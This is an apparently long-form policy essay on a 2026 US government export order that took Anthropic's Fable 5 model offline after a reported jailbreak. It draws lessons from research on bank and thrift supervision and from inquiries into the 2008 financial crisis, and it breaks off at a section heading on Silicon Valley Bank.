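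A week before the letter, President Trump had signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security notes that the government then made Anthropic disable AI systems that allies depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, thinks other countries must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker ones, largely Chinese, that they can run themselves.

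Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, warns against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and that seems right. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and used export law because it was available, in which case the effect on allies was incidental. Even so, a plan that listed whom to call and which partners to exempt would have avoided some of the damage with very little effort. Of the failures in June, this one is the easiest to blame on a lack of preparation.

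### The case that improvisation worked

Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the confusion on officials who had dismissed the risks. He told Politico, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". That claim goes too far, because CAISI had kept testing models throughout and the government had signed agreements to test more.

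The government also got what it wanted quickly. It heard about the jailbreak on a Thursday, and by Friday night nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. Less than three weeks later, the models were back with stronger safeguards. Critics who say a government without the right institutions can't act in time have to explain how this one acted so quickly.

The shutdown was fast partly because the case was easy. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and Anthropic obeyed the same evening even though it disagreed. If the company had published the weights, a letter could not have recalled them. Officials also had to compel Anthropic because their request had failed, and a company willing to fight could have challenged the weakest steps in the legal argument. The speed of the shutdown does not show that the decision was good. Anthropic said it knew of no harm from any jailbreak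 of Fable 5. The benefit of the shutdown may have been small, and every customer lost the models for more than two weeks.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that a government short of ordinary capacity would fall back on drastic action that the president could take alone. That fairly describes what happened a month later. It is only one correct prediction, but they made it before the event, whereas most commentary on the episode came afterward.

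Nobody can observe how a better-prepared American government would have handled the same jailbreak in the same week. It might have left Fable 5 online, delayed its release, or done exactly what this one did. Nobody can therefore calculate from this episode how much damage preparation would have prevented. The episode can still refute sweeping claims, such as that the government was powerless without a new statute, or that good technical work is enough to guide a decision.

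The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the closest available comparison. OpenAI had planned an open release, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The same government, with the same staff and no new law, handled the launch without a recall or an export order. That suggests procedure was a bigger problem than expertise. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the two cases are not independent. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order.

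### Disputed motives

The administration blames Anthropic for the order. A senior official said the company had not taken seriously requests to fix the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Other sources told the outlet that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable's release would be the first test of the June order.

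Others see the order as part of a feud. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two fell out over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export control. At the time, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this explanation, although it was not an order like the one Anthropic eventually received.

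There are at least three more accounts. Froman mentions a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to a powerful version of the model without White House permission. Hoefer cites a single-source report that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, the Washington Post reported that the controls may have been ready before Fable's release, after Anthropic announced on 2 June that 150 more organisations would get Mythos.

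The implications for preparedness depend on the officials' motive. If they were worried about the jailbreak, a trusted assessment might have changed their minds. If they had prepared the controls beforehand, a better channel for Amazon's warning would have made no difference. If they wanted to punish Anthropic, more expertise would not have helped, and a stronger emergency power would have made things worse. The public record does not establish their motive, which limits how much either side can conclude from the episode.

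### The danger of discretionary power

Some critics see the government's excessive power as the main lesson and its lack of capacity as secondary. Four days before the letter, Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rested on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary scheme stopped being voluntary once companies had seen the penalty for refusing. It describes a hypothetical administration that secretly approves early access for one party's national committee before an election and denies it to the other's.

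The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank opposed to this president, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. A trade group that represents AI companies also asked for a formal process, and an adviser to several leading developers said the developers were "walking on eggshells" for fear of export controls. When asked about rulemaking, Kessler replied that more regulation does not mean more national security.

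The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it, and that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, act as outside assessors.

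Published technical findings would limit officials' discretion, because an official who ignores them has to explain why. If CAISI had been free to publish its assessment of Fable's safeguards, it would have been harder for Lutnick to act without giving reasons and for Anthropic to be selective about the findings.

### The accord, the task force and outside auditors

The White House accord of 29 September left the arrangements voluntary. On 4 October, President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and operators of critical infrastructure. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA, the agency that normally works with those operators, had no visible part in it. CISA was still missing a month later, when experts warned in *As the White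 House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

This only partly supports the argument about unbuilt capacity. CISA had fewer staff than before, but the June order had still given it several jobs, including helping to design the model tests. Its absence in October looks more like a choice than a result of short staffing. A task force can make little use of skilled staff it does not include, and a new body would need years to build the relationships that CISA has with utilities and hospitals.

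Outside auditors could supply some of the technical staff that the government lacks. According to Transformer, the draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor and would put CAISI in charge of licensing and overseeing the auditors. Developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. A dispute over the bill's provision on overriding state AI laws all but ended its chances in this Congress. Even if it passed, CAISI would still need staff with enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

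## Bank examiners: natural experiments in lost supervision

American banking offers something close to the comparison nobody can make directly for June 2026, between the government as it was and a better-staffed one. Several times since 1980, some banks lost their supervisors or got stricter ones while similar banks did not. Economists distinguish bank regulation, the rules on what a bank may do, from bank supervision, the work of officials who visit banks, judge their condition and press them to fix problems. Freeman and Jacobs make much the same distinction between substantive and structural deregulation. When banks under identical rules behave differently after some lose their supervisors, the most likely reason is the loss of staff.

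### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

The best example involves savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to people buying homes. In 1980 they held about a quarter of the assets of all American deposit-taking institutions. A federal fund insured most of their deposits, so depositors had little reason to care whether a thrift was sound. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 let thrifts make riskier property investments, such as loans on commercial buildings and loans to developers for land and construction. Few thrift managers had experience with such investments.

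Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the thrifts. The ninth covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas from an office in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress kept it there until their influence faded after a powerful senator died in 1977. In 1983 the national board approved a move to Dallas for reasons unrelated to how risky the district's thrifts were. The official reason was easier travel, and a government survey found that the thrifts neither clearly favoured nor opposed the move.

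The office moved that September, within a few months of the approval, and offered its staff meagre relocation packages. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Nearly all the others were clerical staff or junior assistants. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that only two field agents remained to watch almost 500 thrifts, and that they split the district along the Red River. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally had at most three thrifts.

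The office's president had warned before the move that such people would be hard to replace. At the end of 1983 the Reagan administration also ordered a reduction in staff, and the district needed an exemption to hire more examiners. In fiscal 1984, 43 percent of its examiners were trainees, about twice the share across all districts. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent in the year after the move, and many of the remaining examinations lasted only part of a day. The loss began by accident, but a general policy of smaller government probably slowed the recovery.

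### Comparing thrifts under the same rules

At the end of 1982, thrifts in the ninth district already had 9.8 percent of their assets in the riskier property investments, compared with 7.3 percent elsewhere. Comparing the two groups after the move would therefore exaggerate its effect. Comparing the district with its own past would also mislead, because thrifts everywhere were still adjusting to the new laws. Kandrac and Schlusche used a difference-in-differences comparison, which deals with both problems by subtracting one change from another:

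effect = (change in the ninth district) − (change in other districts)

For example, if the risky share rose by 6 percentage points in the ninth district and by 1 point elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 5 points. The comparison included only federally chartered thrifts, about 170 of them in the district, because these faced nearly identical rules in every district.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the office had stayed in Little Rock. Nobody can check that directly, but the groups had moved in parallel before the relocation. The obvious rival explanation is oil, which had fed a property boom in Texas. So Kandrac and Schlusche compared thrifts in Arkansas with those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to a different district. Oil mattered little to either state, yet they still found an effect of about 5 points after allowing for differences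 between the states' economies and thrifts. Within the ninth district, Texan thrifts did not increase their risk significantly more than the district's other thrifts.

They also ran a placebo test, which applies the same method to a group that the event should not have affected. They matched each thrift with the two most similar commercial banks in the same district, which other agencies supervised. A local boom would have changed these banks' lending, but the move would not. The banks showed no statistically significant change. The 2018 draft describes the estimate for banks as a thousand times smaller than the one for thrifts, but this is probably a mix-up of units, because the margin of error for banks is also hundreds of times smaller. If the bank figure is a fraction and not a percentage, the banks' risky share rose by 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, about a tenth of the effect on thrifts,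 which still supports the conclusion but less dramatically.

### More risk and slower closures

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), the first version of the study, estimated that risky property investments rose by as much as 5 percentage points of assets, without controlling for differences in local economies. The 2018 draft adds those controls and estimates a rise of 3.3 to 3.6 points. These are averages for the period up to mid-1985, and by the end of that year the gap had passed 7 points. Thrifts' net worth averaged about 3.5 percent of their assets by then, so modest losses on the extra loans could ruin many of them. The published article, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reaches the same conclusions about lending, failures and closures.

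Thrifts in the district also grew 15 to 21 percent more than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, so they looked safer to any official who read only those ratios. But the rise came from accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, and without these their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets. The quarterly reports that the Commerce Department once proposed to collect from AI developers could have misled officials in the same way if nobody had been able to check them.

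Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 extra failures to the loss of supervisors, at a cost of $5.4 billion. These figures are much rougher than the lending estimate. They used other districts to calculate how much each kind of risky investment raised the chance of failure, then applied the result to the ninth district and got a rise of 5 percentage points on a base of 26 percent. Five percent of almost 500 thrifts is about 24, so the figure seems to include the state-chartered thrifts that the main comparison left out. They calculated the cost by assuming that each extra failure was as expensive as the district's average, about $225 million. The average federally chartered thrift there had only $126 million in assets at the end of 1982, so a few very large failures may account for much of the total.

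They also compared failures in the district between 1983 and 1990 with failures elsewhere, first for thrifts and then for commercial banks.

| Failures in the ninth district, compared with elsewhere | Thrifts | Commercial banks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the failure, as a share of assets | 30 to 48 points higher | between 3 points lower and 3 points higher |
| Share of assets passed to the acquirer | 9 to 12 points lower | up to 6 points higher |
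| Net worth six months before failure, with controls | 1.6 to 1.9 points lower | 0.5 to 0.8 points lower |
| Odds of net worth below 3 percent a year before failure | 2.3 to 3.4 times as high | 0.9 to 1.4 times as high |

The last two rows suggest that the thrifts had been in serious trouble for longer before anyone closed them. An insolvent thrift that stays open can keep gambling with insured deposits, and the insurance fund pays if the gamble fails. But too few thrifts had failed before 1983 for a before-and-after comparison. Something else about the district's thrifts could have made their failures expensive, and the comparison with banks only partly rules that out.

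### The six-week repair in 1986

At the beginning of 1986, the chairman of the national board asked the other eleven districts to help the ninth. Kandrac and Schlusche report that ten lent a total of 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, while San Francisco kept its staff because Californian thrifts were in trouble too. Many thrifts in the ninth district had not had a full examination for two or three years. Examinations more than tripled from 1985, enforcement actions rose by 76 percent, and staff made over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

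The gap in risky investment then stopped widening, which is good evidence that thrifts respond to the presence of supervisors, even visiting ones who know nothing about them. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the original effect because the main statistical tests end in June 1985. Falling oil prices may also have made new property loans less attractive in the district.

The visiting examiners could stop thrifts from taking on more risk, but they could not undo loans already made, and many of the failures came later. Bringing them in worked within weeks, but officials had waited more than two years to try it. The district's own capacity took at least as long to recover. The Agriculture Department's research agencies also took about two years to recover from their 2019 move, and Britain took about two years to expand its AI institute. Thrift supervision was an established occupation,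 though, and a new one could take longer to build.

### Closed field offices and extra attention

One relocation is a single event, so studies with other designs matter. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) studied the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks. They used three decades of its internal telephone directories to find out when it opened and closed field offices. The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business and could absorb the smaller one, so the closures had little to do with the condition of the banks the small office supervised.

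Those banks took more risk afterwards than other banks in the same metropolitan area. Their capital ratio fell by 3.7 percent, for example from 8 percent of assets to about 7.7, because they paid out 10 percent more in dividends. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC did not supervise, showed no such effect. The failure rate rose two to three years after a closure, but by only 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points a quarter on average, and the lower estimate is barely significant.

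The rules had not changed, and OCC headquarters still received every bank's accounts, but it probably lost the information that examiners pick up in person. In *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Gopalan and coauthors point out that the effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between a bank and its supervisors. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The effects of regulatory office closures on bank behavior*, also found that banks took more risk after their local office closed, and that these banks had larger loan losses and more failures in the 2008–2009 crisis. Part of the cost of lost supervision may therefore stay hidden until a crisis.

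Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied banks that got extra supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, whose boundaries have hardly changed since 1913. Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks, even if those banks would not rank among the largest in another district. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. The study matched the top banks in each district with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts.

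The top banks received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. Their share of bad loans was 15 to 25 percent lower, and the benefit was greatest in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues concede that a district's leading banks may differ in other ways, such as facing less competition. They also cannot tell which supervisory activities made the difference.

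### Stricter supervisors

The closure of one supervisory agency, however, brought a gain rather than a loss. In 2011 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform after the 2008 crisis, abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and had overseen failed lenders such as Washington Mutual. Supervision of its banks passed to the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) compared these banks with others lending in the same county in the same year.

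The new supervisors were stricter, making banks admit more losses on their loans and demanding better risk management, and more directors and executives left. The banks nevertheless increased their lending to small businesses by about 10 percent. The increase came from well-capitalised banks, while those with less capital than average cut such lending. Granja and Leuz think better management explains much of the increase, though the banks were also moving away from mortgages after the housing crash. Supervision became stronger after the old agency was abolished, so it would be wrong to count the abolition as a loss of capacity. An AI testing office could likewise keep its staff and budget but become too lenient to be of much use.

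*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) offers the closest recent parallel to the slow closures in the ninth district. Some banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so it was close to chance which kind a bank had when the 2008 crisis began. Federal examiners tend to be stricter. Of the banks that failed, those under stricter supervision closed about a year sooner, and their losses to the insurance fund were about 9 percent lower relative to assets. The average failure cost about 23 percent of assets. Some of that saving may arise because strict supervisors close banks that are still in relatively good condition.

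Stricter supervision also made failure more likely. This is consistent with the thrift study, because a count of failures includes both banks that ruin themselves and insolvent banks that officials decide to close. The timing and cost of failures are better measures of how well supervisors did. Stricter supervision also led banks to lend less during the crisis. *Bank Supervision*, a review of the field by Hirtle and Kovner (2020), found that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking but that researchers agree less about its drawbacks.

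The finding by Correia and colleagues most relevant to preparedness is that supervisors were so short of staff at the height of the crisis that they had to concentrate on banks they had already identified as troubled. An early judgement therefore affected how closely they watched a bank for years. If AI evaluators were equally short of staff in an emergency, they too would have to rely on what they had learned beforehand. An AI emergency might also come with much less warning than bank supervisors usually have. They anticipated most failures between 2000 and 2023, and runs like the one at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 were rare.

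### How well the comparison fits AI

The banking studies strongly support the claim that staff matter even when the rules stay the same. But bank supervisors mostly do day-to-day oversight, which proponents of the unbuilt-capacity argument try to keep separate from preparedness. Thrifts took more risk after 1983 because fewer people were checking on them. AI developers faced no comparable mandatory examinations in 2025, because CAISI tested their models only by agreement. The lending results are therefore weak evidence of what developers would do if CAISI lost staff. They better support the case for binding AI rules, and they suggest that those rules would achieve little without examiners.

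Slow closure is a better match because officials faced with a dangerous model would have a similar task. Someone has to notice that a thrift is insolvent, judge how bad the position is and use a legal power to close it, and delay makes the damage worse. Preparedness and ordinary oversight still overlap in this case. *Regulation, Supervision, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Repullo, 2025) models a supervisor who gathers private information about a bank's solvency and may close it early. In that model, the prospect of early closure discourages the bank from taking risks. An AI developer that expected a quick and well-informed suspension might likewise test its models more carefully, so an emergency power could be useful even in years without an emergency. If the developer expected a badly informed suspension, it might put more effort into pleasing officials than into testing.

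The evidence also concerns capacity that a government had and then lost. None of these studies compares a supervised industry with one that never had supervisors, so they fit Callahan's complaint about weakened expertise better than Bailey's complaint about institutions that do not exist.

The thrift study also cannot show whether losing staff did more harm than loosening rules. Thrifts could make the risky investments only because the laws of 1980 and 1982 allowed them, and those laws applied in every district. Under the older, tighter rules, the same resignations would probably have done less harm. The staff losses and looser rules made each other's effects worse, which a calculation that simply adds their separate effects would miss.

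The kind of staff also mattered. The thrift system's examiners mostly checked accounts for technical compliance and had no authority to question what a thrift's assets were worth. Supervisors could judge this and press the board to act. Both kinds of work declined after the move, so the study does not show how much each contributed. But extra examiners with such a narrow job might have missed much of the danger. An AI office that only checked whether developers had filed the right documents would have the same weakness.

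The effects are unlikely to be the same size in AI. Deposit insurance gave thrifts an unusually strong reason to gamble, because someone else would bear much of the loss. AI developers have no such insurance and would suffer from a disaster involving their own model, though they would not bear all the harm to others.

### Whether AI has examiners to borrow

Restoring supervision in 1986 depended on 250 trained examiners who were already working elsewhere. Bank supervision still has a large pool of them. Correia and colleagues cite estimates of more than 3,000 full-time examiners at the OCC and more than 2,300 at the Federal Reserve. CAISI is far smaller and has no sister offices to lend it staff.

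It could seek help from Britain's AI Security Institute, the NSA, independent testers such as METR or, despite the conflict of interest, the developers' own staff. If officials build the reserve of outside experts that the president has ordered, it would be the closest equivalent to the visitors of 1986. The reserve would be least reliable when several developers were in trouble at once and wanted their specialists back, much as San Francisco kept its supervisors.

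The pool of bank examiners is shrinking. The FDIC's workforce fell by about 20 percent in 2025, from more than 6,300 to just over 5,000, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* (2026). The division that deals with failed banks lost 22 percent of its staff, and 28 percent of those who remained could retire in 2026. In a survey reported in *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover* (Alix, 2026), 35 percent of bank leaders thought their latest examiner was inexperienced compared with previous years, including 42 percent at FDIC-supervised banks. Bankers' impressions are a weak measure of skill, and the survey does not show that banks are taking more risk as a result. Still, the reported inexperience resembles that of the ninth district in 1984, when trainees made up a large share of the examination staff.

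The visitors in 1986 also had common rules to apply. A supervisor from Atlanta knew how much capital a federally chartered thrift in Texas had to hold, which investments it could make and what officials could do if it broke the rules. An evaluator sent to an AI company would find no comparable federal standard for how dangerous a model is allowed to be, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. The laws in California, New York and the European Union would let an evaluator check the much narrower question of whether a developer had reported what it should.

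Visits can be useful even without such a standard. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides on recent research, notes that bank examiners add nonpublic information and that on-site examinations make their ratings more informative. Evaluators inside an AI company might also learn things that its published test results leave out. But they would have to invent a standard before they could tell officials whether to act, and they would have little time for that in an emergency.

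## Financial crises of 2008 and 2023: what official inquiries found missing

The studies of bank examiners measured the effect of losing staff, which is one kind of government capacity. Official inquiries into financial crises also cover information, legal authority and emergency powers, but they provide weaker evidence about causes because they have no comparison group. The most ambitious was the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009 with the power to compel bankers and officials to hand over documents.

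The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found the government "ill prepared" for the crisis of 2008, which supports the argument that the government had failed to build the capacity it needed. But the commission also found that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". If that is right, additional capacity might also have gone unused.

The 2008 crisis began when American house prices fell and lenders faced losses on subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, testified at the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's hearing *Too Big to Fail* (2010) that these losses were too small to explain the damage. He blamed weaknesses already in the financial system and gaps in the government's tools for responding. Investment banks and other firms outside ordinary bank regulation had come to depend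 on very short-term loans, and in 2007 and 2008 their lenders withdrew their funding, much as depositors do in a bank run.

### Derivatives outside federal reporting

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Firms trade many derivatives privately, or "over the counter". The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 barred federal and state agencies from regulating most of this trade, so federal reporting requirements did not cover most of it. Supervisors could ask a bank about its own contracts, but nobody in government could see who owed what to whom across the market.

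The commission's majority called the act a key turning point. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what losses Lehman's derivatives could cause at other firms. The insurance company AIG had sold credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, on huge quantities of mortgage securities. When AIG could not pay, officials rescued it because they feared its collapse would bring down other firms.

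The act is the closest parallel to the AI case in the 2008 record, because it stopped the government from building a source of information it had never had. That information might not have helped, because the commission found that AIG's own senior managers did not know the terms and risks of the company's swaps, and a company can report only what it knows. AI developers could likewise be unaware of some of a model's abilities. The act also meant that nobody required AIG to hold reserves against its swaps. A reserve requirement would have limited the losses even if no official had read the reports, so the lack of one probably did more harm in this case than the lack of information.

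### Twenty people for five investment banks

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a voluntary programme to supervise the largest investment banks. It directly oversaw five: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They joined partly because members could calculate their capital by a more favourable method, and partly because the European Union threatened to restrict firms that had no supervisor for the whole group.

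The programme had only about 13 people monitoring the firms and seven more inspecting them, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). By comparison, the Fed later assigned 20 people to Silicon Valley Bank alone, a bank about a third of Lehman's size. The SEC inspectors had no head of office, and they completed no inspections in the 18 months after they took over the work from another part of the agency.

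The inspector general also found failures that staff shortages don't explain. The monitors knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers were short of staff and sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages. But the monitors did not make the firm reduce its risk. Bear Stearns also met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, so a larger staff that only checked compliance would have found little wrong.

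The SEC was also slow to review Bear Stearns's 2006 annual report. Its reviewers took seven and a half months to send the bank their questions, including some about its exposure to subprime mortgages. The answers were due in October 2007, but the SEC kept granting extensions, and the bank replied at the end of January 2008. The second reviewer finished reading the reply on 2 April, more than two weeks after Bear Stearns had collapsed and agreed to a sale.

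The inspector general did not claim that any of this caused the collapse, and SEC managers rejected five of the 26 recommendations. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, was firmer when he closed the programme that September, saying "Voluntary regulation does not work," according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* records that Cox was asking Congress for more power, which gave him a reason to blame the programme's voluntary status. But SEC staff also complained that a firm's right to leave made it harder to impose stricter requirements. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements too, and its evaluators may face the same difficulty with a developer that dislikes their findings.

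### No procedure for closing Lehman or AIG

When an ordinary bank fails, the FDIC takes it over, protects insured depositors, and sells or closes the business. A law from the early 1990s sets out when the FDIC must step in. In 2008 regulators had no equivalent system for a large financial firm that was not a bank. They could take over some of its subsidiaries, but for the parent company they had to choose between bankruptcy and a rescue.

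In March 2008 the Fed helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns. On 15 September Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy without a government rescue, and the next day the Fed rescued AIG. The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission thought this inconsistency had added to the panic.

Officials recognized at the time that they lacked a procedure. At the Fed's policy meeting of 15 and 16 September, Bernanke said that they had no criteria for intervening, no financial backing from the Treasury and no clear guidance from Congress. According to the transcript quoted by American Banker, he called himself "decidedly confused and very muddled about this". Thomas Hoenig, president of the Kansas City Fed, wanted a version of the FDIC's process for firms that were too big to fail. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed called the handling of Lehman a calculated bet. These remarks are better evidence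 than later testimony because the speakers did not yet know how the crisis would end or how an inquiry would judge them.

The government also lacked the power to invest in a failing firm or guarantee its debts. Congress created a $700 billion fund on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. This shows that legislators can grant a missing power within weeks when frightened enough, but during those weeks the country went through what the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the worst market disruption in postwar American history.

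### Whether the Fed could have saved Lehman

The Fed did have one broad emergency power. It normally lends only to banks and similar institutions that take deposits, but section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, added during the Depression, allows it to lend to others in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The loan must be secured to the satisfaction of the regional Federal Reserve bank that makes it. In practice, the borrower pledges assets (collateral) that the Fed can keep if the loan isn't repaid.

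Under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the Fed set up the Primary Dealer Credit Facility in March 2008 to lend to investment banks. It seems to have helped. In an email that June, published by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), William Dudley of the New York Fed told colleagues that without the facility Lehman might have had "a full blown liquidity crisis".

Bernanke, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, have all said that the law prevented them from saving Lehman in September. Bernanke said the firm lacked the collateral to borrow what it needed. Even with a loan, he said, lenders and customers would have kept withdrawing money and Lehman would have failed, leaving taxpayers with tens of billions of dollars in losses.

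Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, rejects this account. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, starts with a worst case. Lehman had about $570 billion in assets and about the same in liabilities, of which $115 billion was unsecured debt not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded repayment at once and Lehman could sell nothing, it would have needed

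$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion

and could have pledged all $570 billion of its assets. Ball thinks it would really have needed about $88 billion to stay open for some weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion in collateral of the kinds the credit facility accepted.

The worst-case calculation is fragile because lenders usually value collateral at less than its market price. A discount of just over 20 percent would have left Lehman with too little collateral for the loan. Under the more realistic estimate, the $131 billion in collateral would have covered the loan even if the Fed had discounted it by up to a third.

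Ball's strongest evidence is what officials said and did. In the records from before the bankruptcy, he found almost no discussion of Lehman's collateral and none of whether section 13(3) allowed a loan. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds", partly because investors had had time to prepare. Bernanke did not cite a shortage of collateral until two weeks later. The commission asked him in writing how large the shortfall was, but he never gave a figure. The Fed also refused to let Lehman's London business use the credit facility, then let the London businesses of three of Lehman's rivals use it a week later.

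Bernanke explained his change of account by telling the commission that he had kept quiet about the Fed's inability to save Lehman because admitting it might have started runs on other firms. He said he regretted not being more straightforward. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* also doubts Ball's conclusions, questioning whether Lehman was solvent, whether the Fed could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. Solvency is a close question even on Ball's figures, which put Lehman's net worth between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. Ball replies that section 13(3), as it stood in 2008, did not require a borrower to be solvent.

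Ball argues persuasively that legal doubts did not drive the decision to let Lehman fail, but his claim that a loan would have worked is harder to test. He thinks Paulson in effect made the decision, although the Fed had the legal authority, and that Paulson feared another unpopular bailout. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave several reasons for the lack of a rescue, including political and philosophical ones.

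If Ball is right, Lehman is a poor example of missing legal authority, because the government had an emergency power and chose not to use it. A procedure for closing large firms might still have helped by giving Paulson an alternative to a bailout or a disorderly bankruptcy. The vague wording of section 13(3) also made it easy for officials to decide first and find the legal reason later, and any broadly worded emergency power over AI would carry the same risk.

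### Why the commission split

The ten commissioners had the same documents and witnesses but disagreed about the causes. The six Democrats endorsed the report, three Republicans wrote a joint dissent, and the fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, dissented alone, according to HousingWire.

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed weak regulation and supervision, along with reckless management, and concluded that the 2008 crisis had been avoidable. Its best example of a regulator not using its power was the Fed's failure to set standards for mortgage lending. The Fed could have set them for all lenders, but the rules it adopted in 2001 ended up covering about 1 percent of loans. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke called this the Fed's most severe failure in the crisis. The Fed could have written broader rules without a larger staff or a new law.

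Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, who dissented jointly from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble. They pointed out that countries with quite different regulation had suffered crises too. That is a serious objection to blaming any one American law, though American mortgage losses could also have spread to well-regulated countries. Wallison blamed government housing policy, which in his view had pushed lenders and the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into risky loans. The majority replied that Fannie and Freddie had followed Wall Street into that market, and that borrowers were much less likely to fall behind on Fannie and Freddie loans than on comparable ones. According to a report by the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2011), the other Republican commissioners also rejected Wallison's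 position.

An inquiry like this can establish what officials knew, when they knew it and which powers they had, and it can expose contradictions, as the questioning of Bernanke did. It cannot show that the crisis was avoidable, because nobody can observe how 2008 would have gone with stricter lending rules or a better-staffed SEC. Inquiries also study failures, so they rarely examine how many firms with equally thin supervision survived. At the hearing, Thomas told Bernanke that gaps are easy to name afterwards and hard to find in advance.

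### Silicon Valley Bank

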